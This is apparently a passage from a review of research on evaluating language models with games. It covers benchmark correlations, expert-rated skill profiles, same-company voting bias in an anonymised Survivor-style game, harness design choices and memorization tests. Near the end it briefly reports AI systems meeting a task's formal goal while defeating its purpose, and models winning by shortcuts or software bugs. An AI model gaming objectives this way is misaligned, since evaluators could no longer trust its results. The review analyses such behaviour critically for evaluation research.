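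*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compares eight open-weight models on two large question sets, the cooperative word games of clembench, and tests that each target a single ability. Scores for logical and causal reasoning correlated with scores on both the question sets and the games. Scores for working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with scores on the games.

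Planning, however, correlated more strongly with the question sets than with the games. This casts some doubt on the claim that games are good tests of planning, although Taboo and Wordle need less of it than chess does. Comparing eleven abilities with two kinds of test also produces 22 correlations, and about one of them would look significant by chance even if none were real. Momentè and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. They also had the models answer without first reasoning in writing, whereas the strongest models now do reason in writing first.

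Their other main result was that games separated the models more clearly than the question sets did. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had similar scores on the question sets but very different scores in several games. A wider spread is useful only if it comes from differences in the ability being tested, and some of the spread in games may come from models failing to follow the required format.

### Losing and failing to finish

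*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* separates poor play from running out of time or repeatedly making invalid moves. It fits a statistical model to about 38,000 TextArena matches, with 57 AI models, 30 games and some human players. One part of the statistical model estimates how likely a match is to end early for either of those reasons. The other estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss in matches that finish properly.

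Suppose one model completes 70% of its games and wins 60% of those, while another completes every game and wins 45%. If a game ended by an invalid move counts as a loss, the first model wins only 42% overall and ranks lower, even though it plays better when it obeys the rules. A developer would want to know that invalid moves are lowering its score, because fixing them is a different job from improving strategy.

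Both parts of the statistical model use the same small set of skills, with estimates of how much of each skill a language model has and how much each game requires. The researchers also use these skills to predict results on other tasks, such as mathematics problems. Predicting those results is a stronger test than fitting the game results. But to show that particular skills matter, the predictions would also have to be better than ones based on a language model's size or a single overall rating.

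### Puzzle duels

In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), models set puzzles for each other, much as in MathQuiz. Each puzzle is a short program that checks an answer, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return "true". The model that proposes the puzzle must also provide a solution. If that solution fails, the opponent gets a point. If it works and the opponent can't solve the puzzle, the proposer gets a point. If both succeed, the round is a draw.

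Eighteen models played 918 duels of 14 rounds each, at a total cost of about $2,400. Henniger and Poesia then compared the results with five benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlations, first for the overall rating and then for the share of rounds won in each role:

| Benchmark | Overall | As solver | As proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written academic questions) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
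| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| TextQuests (text adventures) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Henniger and Poesia say that their ranking closely matches Humanity's Last Exam, but the figure for that exam, 0.69, is the lowest overall figure in the table. Among the 14 models with exam scores, GLM-5.2 came fourth on the exam but only tenth in the duels. Luck in the duels explains little of the difference, since three complete repetitions of the tournament gave almost the same ranking, with correlations of 0.95.

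These results are good evidence of convergent validity but weaker evidence of discriminant validity, because the duel results agree about equally well with results on science questions and text adventures. We would expect this if the duels mainly measured a model's general strength. Such a test can still be valuable, especially at this price, but we learn little from it about separate abilities.

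We may learn more by looking at the two roles separately. Solving correlated most strongly with science and text adventures, and proposing with ARC-AGI-2, while programming was much more closely related to solving than to proposing. With so few models, some of this could be chance, and good solvers were usually good proposers too (a correlation of 0.81). But a model can be much better at one role than the other. GPT-5.5 with low reasoning effort solved 89.3% of the valid puzzles it received, the fifth-best result, but it won only 9.5% of its rounds as proposer and ranked 14th overall. The overall rating would have misled a user who wanted a problem-solver.

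### Six abilities from ten games

Game Arena tries to describe such differences with a skill profile for each model. Plomecka and colleagues recruited 15 AI researchers who specialize in games or play them enthusiastically, none of them authors of the paper. The researchers rated how much each game demands of six abilities, from 0 (absent) to 5 (defining). These are the average ratings for six of the ten games, rounded to one decimal place:

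| Game | Planning | Tactics | Spatial reasoning | Beliefs under uncertainty | Social reasoning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Dots and Boxes | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Dark Hex | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Poker | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Bargaining | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Word Association | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

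The next step combines these ratings with the models' results. For each game, the software takes a model's average expected score against the other models and subtracts one half, which gives a positive margin for an above-average player. It multiplies this margin by the game's rating for an ability, then averages over all the games the model has played:

ability score = average of (margin in the game × the game's demand for the ability)

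Suppose a model has played only chess and poker, with margins of +0.10 and −0.05. Its planning score is (0.10 × 4.9 − 0.05 × 2.9) / 2, or about 0.17. Its beliefs score is (0.10 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 4.9) / 2, or about −0.10. The software then rescales each ability so that the weakest of the 39 models gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. A planning score of 0 therefore means that a model came last in this group, not that it cannot plan.

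This calculation uses only the game results and the experts' opinions, without any direct observation of a model planning or forming a belief. If the experts are wrong about what a game requires, the profile is wrong too, and more matches will not correct it. The experts' overall agreement was fairly good, at 0.745 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But it was only 0.34 for Dark Hex, which four people rated, and only three people knew the Coin Game or Lines of Action well enough to rate them.

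The profile also can't clearly separate all six abilities. Across the ten games, the average ratings for planning and tactics have a correlation of 0.92, as do those for beliefs and social reasoning, so a model that gains in one ability in either pair will almost automatically gain in the other. Only Word Association demands much language ability, so a model's language score depends heavily on that one game.

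### Two models with nearly equal ratings

Plomecka and colleagues illustrate the profiles with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were almost tied in the first release of the ten-game leaderboard, at 247.0 and 243.3. Opus 5 has higher scores for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning. Sol has higher scores for beliefs, social reasoning and language. Their matches against each other partly support this:

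| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Sol won all eight chess games against Opus 5, although the experts gave chess the highest planning rating of any game. Sol's chess rating, based on games against the whole pool, is also 441 points higher, so the wins were not just a lucky run. Opus 5 won most of the games of Dark Hex, despite its hidden stones, and tied with Sol in the Coin Game, which the experts rated 4 for both beliefs and social reasoning.

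So the evidence supports the claim that Opus 5 is better at four of the five open board games and Sol is better at chess, poker and bargaining, but not the broader claim that Opus 5 plans better and Sol is better at reading others. The language comparison is weaker still, because Opus 5 has no current results in Word Association and its language score comes almost entirely from bargaining and poker.

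Effort may explain some of the differences between the models' results. In the four board games where Opus 5 was ahead, it used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol. In poker and bargaining, Sol used more than twice as many as Opus 5. In chess, the two used almost the same number, and Sol won every game. Giving both models the same amount of reasoning in every game would help separate effort from ability.

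An average can also hide a weakness. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks at or near the top on all six abilities even though it came last in Dots and Boxes, which the experts rated 4 for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning.

For now, the profiles mostly relabel game results. They are useful for choosing games, since they show that the suite has only one real test of language. To test whether "planning" is more than a label, researchers could calculate each model's planning score without chess and see whether it predicts the chess results better than the overall rating does. Plomecka and colleagues describe the profiles as relative summaries, not absolute measurements of ability.

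### Winning with a wrong belief

A more direct approach is to ask models what they believe during a game and check the answers. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) did this with a chess variant called Regent Chess. A player wins by capturing the opponent's "Regent", which starts as the king. From their fourth turn, players can secretly transfer that status to another piece, and can do so again later. On every turn, the model had to choose a move and state how likely each of several enemy pieces was to be the Regent. The software recorded which piece was actually the Regent, so Joshi could check these probabilities afterward.

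Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had considered more than 50% likely to be the Regent, and one of them was. Joshi also calculated the model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the piece was the Regent, 0 if not). A lower score is better. The model scored 0.1445 over all its captures, while giving every enemy piece the same probability would have scored 0.0203.

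The task was hard and may have been impossible to do well. The opponent was a simple program that moved its Regent at nearly random times, and even a program built to track the Regent could not reliably do better than assigning equal probabilities to the pieces. Pieces that are easy to capture are also less likely to be the Regent. The model's mistake was therefore being confident with little reason, rather than failing to find the Regent.

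Other models were right more often, but on much less data. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 confident captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. When Joshi let Gemini 3 Flash write up to four times as much per turn, it was right in 4 of 10. Only the difference between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically clear.

In one game, Flash-Lite gave a 70% probability that the opponent's Regent was on one square, 20% that it was on another, and zero that it was on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, so the model won. A leaderboard would count this as a success in a game of hidden information, although the model's stated belief about the Regent's location was completely wrong.

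Stated probabilities may not match whatever determines a model's moves, so they are an imperfect guide to its beliefs too. In 73.6% of captures where Flash-Lite had named at least two possible Regents, it took a piece it had not named. But someone who plans to let a model act alone whenever it says it is confident needs its stated probabilities to be accurate, and win rates don't measure that.

### Game ratings and real work

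None of these studies compares game ratings with how well models do an actual job. Joshi does not claim that results in Regent Chess carry over to real tasks. EconoTimes pointed out that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, it gave no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of tasks from professional work.

The closest comparison here is with SWE-Bench Pro, which uses tasks from real software projects. Henniger and Poesia list scores on it for nine models that are also on Game Arena's ten-game leaderboard:

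| Model | Game Arena rating | Humanity's Last Exam | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 43.6% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 228 | 45.9% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 40.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 178 | 42.2% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 178 | 36.6% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 122 | 39.0% | 60.9% |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 106 | 30.2% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 21.1% | 53.8% |
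| GPT-5.4 mini | 81 | 23.5% | 37.9% |

For these nine models, Game Arena's ranking correlates at 0.93 with Humanity's Last Exam but only 0.27 with SWE-Bench Pro. The second figure is very uncertain. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. The scores also come from public leaderboards that may have used different settings, and OpenAI's audit found that many SWE-Bench Pro tasks were faulty.

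Even so, the table gives little reason to choose a programming assistant by its game rating. The three Claude models have the three highest programming scores but rank fourth, sixth and eighth of the nine models in games. GPT-5.5 leads in games, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 12 percentage points higher on the programming tasks.

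## Does removing the judge remove bias?

Removing the judge largely removes bias in chess. The software works out the result from the position on the board, so a model can't win by writing long, confident or flattering answers. Counting chips in poker or boxes in Dots and Boxes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion either. But some games end in a vote, and the voters are then effectively judges.

Other games fall between these two cases. In Bargaining, software calculates the scores, but a model still needs its opponent to accept a deal. In Werewolf, a persuasive werewolf can survive the vote. A fluent style might sway a model in these games as easily as it sways a judge. But a player that is swayed gets a worse deal or loses the game, while an outside judge or a player already out of the game loses nothing by choosing the wrong answer.

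### A game decided by the losers

Agent Island, which Murphy modeled on the reality television show *Survivor*, gives exactly those players the last word. Seven models take part, each under a random label such as "PXBB" that hides its name and maker. Each of the five elimination rounds works as follows:

1. Every remaining player, in random order, picks another player for a short private conversation.
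2. Every player makes a speech to the whole group about why it should stay.
3. Every player votes in secret for someone else to leave and writes down a reason. The player with the most votes goes out, and the software breaks ties at random.
4. All seven models, including those already out, update their notes on the game.

Two finalists remain after five rounds. Each makes a last speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A model needs allies to survive, but the players it helps eliminate later decide whether it wins.

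The published record of one game shows how the players vote. With five players left, one called QSZX accused two others, PXBB and XTFR, of coordinating, because their speeches used nearly the same phrases. The accusation was at least partly true, since PXBB had said openly that the two had agreed on what to vote against. Three of the five players still voted QSZX out, and PXBB went on to win. One of the three rated QSZX's speech the lowest in "substance", and another complained that it offered suspicion instead of standards that others could check.

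These are the kinds of reasons an AI judge gives for preferring one essay to another. But they may not have been the real reasons, because XTFR had agreements with the two other players who voted against QSZX.

In Murphy's 999 games between 49 models, OpenAI's models took the first four places, with GPT-5.5 well ahead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came fifth.

### Votes for a relative

Murphy tested whether voters favor models from their own company by looking at final votes in games whose two finalists came from different companies. For each company, Murphy compared how much support its finalists got from its own models and from all other models. Votes from a company's own models aren't enough to show bias, because if OpenAI's models often vote for OpenAI's finalists, those finalists may just play well and be popular with everyone.

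Voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist if it came from their own company, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.7 to 11.8 points. The size of the effect varied between companies. The p-value in the table is the probability of an effect at least this large if voters had no such preference.

| Maker of the finalist | Extra support from the same company's models | p-value |
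|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 points | 0.127 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 0.178 |

Only OpenAI's figure is statistically significant on its own. The p-value for Google implies a range from about −3 to 24 points, so Google's models may favor each other as strongly as OpenAI's do, or not at all. Anthropic's range is narrower, from about −2 to 9 points, so its models probably favor each other less than OpenAI's do, but the data don't rule out a preference.

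The players could not see who had made their opponents, so the cause of this preference is not obvious. A model may recognize a familiar style, as seems to happen when AI judges rank anonymous answers. Models with similar training may have similar ideas about what makes a good player, in which case the vote is sincere. Or they may get along better in the private conversations and become allies, which is a legitimate way to win. The voting figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and they don't account for which of a company's models reached the final.

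Visible labels can influence models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When the participants had no group labels, the models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one in 13.3% of cases. This rose to 16.4% when the labels said that the seven belonged to the model's own family, and fell to 6.9% when the labels said they were GPT models, which none of the 12 were. Only the fall was statistically significant, although ten of the 12 models showed the rise. Most of the effects of group labels disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

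Hiding the names, as Agent Island does, is therefore a sensible precaution, but it did not prevent favoritism. This may be partly because the voters are eliminated players, who can no longer gain or lose anything by their vote. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested 18 models in a point-sharing game and found that a mere group label had a large effect only when the model lost nothing by giving points to others. The comparison is only suggestive, because Agent Island's eliminated players saw no group labels.

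### What a friendly voter is worth

Whatever causes the preference, it breaks the Plackett–Luce model's assumption that the other players don't change the ratio between two models' chances of winning.

Suppose two equally good finalists, one of them from OpenAI, face five voters who decide independently. If none of the voters is from OpenAI, each finalist wins half the time. If one voter is instead an OpenAI model that is 15.7 percentage points more likely than the others to support the OpenAI finalist, that finalist's chance of winning rises to 56%. With two such voters, it rises to 62%. The rating method doesn't record who voted, so it counts the extra wins as skill.

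OpenAI's models filled about a fifth of the seats in Agent Island, so an OpenAI finalist would typically have had about one friendly voter, enough to affect close comparisons. GPT-5.4, in fourth place, has an estimated skill of 2.52, and Claude Opus 4.7 has 2.07. These figures imply that GPT-5.4 would win 55% of games between the two, an advantage no larger than the one friendly voter provides. But favoritism can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over second-placed GPT-5.2, since both come from OpenAI and would benefit equally.

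Murphy's analysis covers only the final vote. Models may also have spared others from the same company in earlier rounds, which would make the total effect larger. One remedy would be to allow only one model from each company in a game. Another would be to estimate company bias together with each model's skill, so that a win counts for less when the jury includes models from the winner's company.

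### Who judges the debates?

ZeroSumEval uses a more conventional jury in its Debate game. The software picks a position from a fixed list, and one model argues for it while the other argues against it. They make opening statements, then take turns replying. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score each side on a set of numerical criteria, and the side with the higher combined score wins.

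GPT-4o was also one of the 13 contestants, so it helped judge its own debates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not compete, but two versions of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for first place across all seven games, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did particularly well in Debate. Khan and colleagues do not report a check for self-preference, so we can't tell how much this arrangement helped either model.

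Having a related model on the jury clearly did not decide every result. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had one and still came last overall, while the reasoning models from Qwen and DeepSeek had none and did much better in Debate than their ordinary counterparts. Debate is also only one of seven games, but a small advantage in one game could create or break a tie for first place.

Gandalf, the password game in ZeroSumEval, tests persuasion without a judge. The attacker still has to persuade its target, but the target does better by resisting, and nobody has to rate the conversation.

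### Choices the rules don't make

Even when the software computes the result, people have to design the test. They decide which games to include, how to show the state of the game, what to tell the models to aim for, how many mistakes to forgive and how long a model may think. Each decision applies equally to all models, but it does not necessarily affect them equally. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues document their choices in detail:

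| | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | The position as a line of code, plus all moves so far | All earlier hands in the episode, including both players' cards | Everything the player has observed, plus its own earlier reasoning |
| Stated goal | Play the strongest move | Maximize expected value | Win as a team, even at the cost of one's own survival |
| After an invalid answer | Three retries, then loss of the game | One retry, then a check or a fold | Several retries, then loss of the turn |

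The choice of games has the most obvious effect. In the chess ranking from November 2026, Google's models took six of the first seven places, but in poker they took none of the first four. Individual models can vary just as much. GPT-5.6 Luna ranks 33rd overall and came last of 39 in the Coin Game, but an organizer who ran only poker would have ranked it seventh of 28.

The format of the input can also affect a model's rating. Game Arena's chess harness gives the position twice, once as code and once as a list of moves, because some early models had trouble reading the code but could follow the moves. If the harness had given only the code, those models would have received lower ratings without being any worse at choosing moves. The experiments in *LMGAME-BENCH* suggest that such effects can be large, since a text description of the screen raised one model's Sokoban score fourfold.

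Game Arena's poker harness changes the game by revealing both players' hands every time. In ordinary poker, a player who folds doesn't have to show its cards, so opponents may never learn whether a bluff worked. Revealing the hands favors models that can find patterns in a long record and puts those that bluff predictably at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable way to test adaptation, but the results may not carry over to ordinary poker.

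Plomecka and colleagues made a less obvious choice in Word Association and the Coin Game: each model plays alongside a copy of itself. In Word Association, a model's clues therefore only need to make sense to a partner with the same associations. A model might do well with clues that would baffle other models or people.

### How many mistakes are too many?

The penalty for illegal moves can affect a ranking as much as the quality of the legal ones. Game Arena allows four attempts at each chess move and doesn't explain what was wrong. ZeroSumEval gives feedback and allows five attempts, but only three in Debate, Gandalf and Liar's Dice, which its designers considered easier to play.

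One extra attempt at a legal move can matter a great deal to a weak player. If a model reaches 20 difficult positions in a game, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of being illegal, it will fail four times in a row in at least one position in about 72% of games. With five attempts, the figure falls to 47%. The extra attempt would make little difference to a model that rarely makes illegal moves. A stricter limit therefore widens the gap between models that often make illegal moves and those that rarely do, however well they understand strategy.

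The penalty for an illegal move is much milder in poker than in chess, so the same weakness can ruin a model's chess rating but do little harm to its poker results. Neither penalty is wrong. A developer who plans to let a model act without supervision may want illegal moves to be penalized heavily, while a researcher interested in strategy may prefer a milder penalty.

### Telling a model what winning means

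Instructions can remove one source of confusion and introduce another. Asking for the strongest move in chess rules out a friendly game, and stating the goal in poker has a similar purpose. Without a stated goal, a model might play cautiously to protect its money, which would be sensible but a poor measure of its skill.

The poker instructions, however, contain much more than a goal. Written with help from professional players, they include advice to play a balanced strategy and a request to explain decisions using standard concepts, such as pot odds, which compare the cost of staying in a hand with the size of the pot. In early trials without this request, models often gave no strategic explanation.

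This is coaching as well as instruction. It may help a model that knows the concepts but wouldn't use them unprompted, and make no difference to one that already uses them. It could hurt a model that misunderstands what balanced play requires. The paper reports no tournament with a simpler prompt, so we don't know whether the coaching changed the models' ranking.

How long a model may take is another choice, which Game Arena mostly leaves to the companies. In the first study, a model had up to 60 minutes for each poker action, and every model ran with its maker's default settings. A model that reasons at length by default therefore plays more thoroughly and costs more to run. This compares the products fairly as customers receive them, but it doesn't show how well the models would play with equal effort.

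### Google as organizer and contestant

All these choices matter more when the organizer is also competing. Google runs Game Arena, selects the games and writes the prompts, and its models hold the first two places in the combined ranking. The project began in a discussion that included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. This could cause bias even without cheating, because developers who test a harness mainly on their own models are likely to find and fix the problems that affect those models first.

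Werewolf gives a concrete example of how this can happen. Under the standard rules, the seer could reveal its role immediately and the doctor could protect it every night, which left the werewolves with little chance. The village won 73.4% of games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared four versions of the rules, with 500 games each, and chose one in which the village won 56.7%. In this version:

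- the doctor can't protect itself, or protect the same player two nights in a row;
- a tied vote eliminates nobody;
- a different player speaks and votes first each round.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight parts in these trials and later came first in the Werewolf tournament. The new rules don't obviously favor it, and the software assigned roles at random. But the researchers balanced the game around one contestant's style of play, and they acknowledge that win rates would differ with other models. Repeating the trials with models from several companies would have avoided the problem.

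There is also good evidence against deliberate favoritism. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published the code, the prompts and the game records, including every action and any reasoning the models provided. Anyone can recalculate the ratings or look for games in which the harness put a model at an unfair disadvantage. Google's models ran through the same kind of public interface as the other models.

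Some of the published results are embarrassing for Google. Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost money in the first poker tournament, and Google's models later came last in poker and in Dots and Boxes. A harness update also raised the rating of a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.6. These results make it unlikely that Google designed the platform to favor its own models, but they can't show that every game is neutral.

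The records also can't show which games and prompts the team considered and rejected. A comparison with Agent Island, a ranking that Google does not run, helps a little. Among the 11 models rated in both Agent Island and Game Arena's ten-game leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is second in Game Arena but eighth in Agent Island, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview is fourth in Game Arena but last in Agent Island.

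This shows that a different choice of game can move the same model from near the top to the bottom, but it is not evidence that Google tilted its ranking. Half of Game Arena's games are board games in which both players see everything, while Agent Island depends on persuasion and has voters who favor OpenAI's finalists. An independent group could test for tilting more directly by repeating Game Arena's chess tournament with its own harness.

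When rules determine the winner, a preference for long answers, flattery or a familiar style can't affect the result of a game. But the design can still be biased, because a prompt may suit one model or a penalty may hurt another. Playing more games doesn't help, since the same prompt and penalty apply every time. The only way to measure these effects is to change the design and play again, which outsiders can do because the design is visible to them. Repeating the whole ten-game suite would be expensive, but leaving out poker would reduce the cost to about $400,000.

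## Can a model win a game by a shortcut?

Even in a game with no judge to flatter, a model can win without the ability the game is meant to test. It may remember good moves instead of working them out, find a routine that beats badly designed rules, or exploit a software bug. Its developer may also have trained it so heavily on one game that its rating is little evidence of how well it does anything else.

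### Memorized openings

The most visible sign of memory in Game Arena is the models' habit of playing the Sicilian Defense. In the Chess Opening variant, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues started games from 20 popular openings instead. The only change in the ranking was that the two Gemini models swapped first and second place, and no rating moved by more than 75 points.

However, the variant is weak evidence about memory in general. Models are most likely to have seen popular openings in training, and each opening fixes only the first move on each side, so the players can still follow lines they know. If all the models know these lines about equally well, memory helps them all play the opening safely but doesn't decide who wins. That would fit the earlier finding that games were level until the middlegame.

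In both versions of the tournament, the models tended to make illegal moves late in the game, which also hints that they rely on memory. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the illegal moves come late partly because models have memorized standard openings. But later positions may simply be harder. For example, a player in check has few legal moves.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

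Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared positions that differ in how familiar they are. They asked models for the best move in 500 positions of each of three types:

- common positions, which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players;
- new positions, which the researchers created by playing ten random moves for each side and which did not appear in the database;
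- scattered positions, with the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed on random squares.

The less familiar the position, the more often the models proposed an illegal move:

| Model | Common | New | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The quality of the legal moves fell too, but Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves stronger evidence. An unfamiliar position may be harder to play well, but a bishop moves the same way in every position, so a model that had fully learned the rules should not break them more often in unfamiliar ones.

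The figures probably exaggerate the problem for Game Arena. Nearly half of Claude's "illegal moves" were answers that the software could not read as a valid move. The models also ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, whereas Game Arena uses the companies' default settings. When Pleiss and colleagues gave an older model, GPT-5, a moderate amount of reasoning, its average loss per move in scattered positions fell by 65% but was still about three pawns, counting each illegal move as a loss of ten. In common positions, it lost only about a tenth of a pawn per move.

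No people took the test, so we don't know how much harder a human player would find the scattered positions. Such positions also rarely arise in real games. The experiment shows that models rely on familiar patterns when they answer quickly, but it doesn't show how much of a model's chess rating comes from those patterns.

### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

Another approach is to keep the game and change its appearance. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe as a game with numbers. Two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game, because the nine numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

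| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Since this square is well known, the researchers also added 5 to every number, so that the winning total became 30. Six small and medium-sized models then played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table gives the share of moves that were as good as any available, leaving out positions in which every move was equally good:

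| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Numbers adding up to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |

When tic-tac-toe was disguised, two models played worse but three others played slightly better, possibly because the models wrote more before each move when the game was harder to recognize. If the models had been relying on memorized tic-tac-toe, the disguise should have made all of them play worse.

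A model could still recognize the game and play from memory, so Rada and Lisý checked how often the models' reasoning summaries mentioned tic-tac-toe. In the version with a total of 30, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's summaries mentioned it in only 26% of cases, yet nearly all the model's moves were optimal. The model may have recognized the game more often without mentioning it.

These results look more encouraging than those from chess, but Rada and Lisý set the models to high reasoning effort, and tic-tac-toe, unlike chess, is small enough to work out completely. Together, the studies suggest that models can do without memory when a game is simple and they have time to think, but depend on it more otherwise.

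### Newly invented games

A model can rely even less on memory if the game did not exist before the test. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates two-player card games with betting. In one of them, each player gets three of the eight cards. A pair of jacks adds three points, each king subtracts three, and players can sometimes look at one of the opponent's cards. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first.

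The researchers then used these results to predict the models' strength in ten new games from the same generator. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual results. Since the games were new, the ranking must reflect something more general than memorized solutions. This could still include knowledge of poker, which resembles the generated games. Shadarevian and colleagues accept this because they want to measure general strategic knowledge.

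*DiG-bench* (2026) also uses new games but, like ARC-AGI-3, does not tell the player the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of its 70 games without the rules and 69 when given a short description of them. The model could evidently play the games and mainly had trouble finding out how they worked. This kind of comparison is a simple way to check that a test measures the intended ability.

Prior knowledge can also be a handicap. A player has to follow the rules as written, but *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) lists "corrected" rules among the models' common mistakes. Common sense suggests that a player who buys one kind of goods should keep any other kind already in stock, but the formal rules of a farming game omitted this. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission.

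### A winning routine in Werewolf

A game's rules may reward something other than the intended skill, even when a model works everything out itself. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had this problem with Werewolf, which they wanted to use to test persuasion and deception.

Under the standard rules, the village could rely on the routine described earlier, in which the seer reveals itself at once and the doctor protects it every night. The researchers changed the rules in three steps:

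| | Standard | Second version | Third version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor may protect itself | Yes | No | No | No |
| Doctor may protect the same player two nights in a row | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result of a tied vote | Random elimination | Random elimination | Nobody goes out | Nobody goes out |
| First to speak and vote | Random | Random | Fixed | Rotates |
| Games won by the village | 73.4% | 72.4% | 60.6% | 56.7% |

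Each change has its own purpose:

- **No self-protection.** A doctor that protects itself every night can survive without any skill at hiding its role.
- **No repeated protection.** The werewolves can now attack a known seer at least every other night, so revealing itself becomes a real risk.
- **No elimination after a tie.** Under the old rule, a divided village still removed somebody, who might happen to be a werewolf. Now it has to agree on a suspect, and the werewolves gain by dividing it.
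- **A rotating order.** Players who speak or vote late know what the others have said or done. Rotation shares this advantage among them.

The village's win rate fell most, by 11.8 percentage points, between the second and third versions. That step changed the tie rule and the speaking order but left the routine intact. The ban on repeated protection, which directly breaks the routine, came only in the last step, along with the rotating order. The win rate fell by 3.9 points in that step, which could be due to chance with 500 games per version. The routine may therefore have contributed less to the village's advantage than Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest. Adding only the ban on repeated protection to the standard rules would test this.

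### Shortcut or good play?

The village's routine is legal and effective, and a player who worked it out from the rules would deserve some credit. It still requires some persuasion, because a werewolf can also claim to be the seer, and the village then has to decide whom to believe.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems found surprising solutions. One is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a stone placed on the fifth line from the edge where Go players learn to use only the third or fourth. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and top players now consider the idea reasonable. In other cases, a system met the formal goal of a task but defeated the task's purpose. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same process produces both kinds of result, because the system searches for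 whatever scores well, whether or not its designers would welcome it.

AlphaGo's move was not a shortcut, because Go is supposed to test whether a player can find strong moves. The Werewolf routine is harder to classify. It is good play if the game is meant to test whether models can find the best strategy under given rules, but a shortcut if the game is meant to measure persuasion, because it reduces the need to persuade anyone. Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on what the organizer wants to measure, so organizers have a good reason to state this before the tournament.

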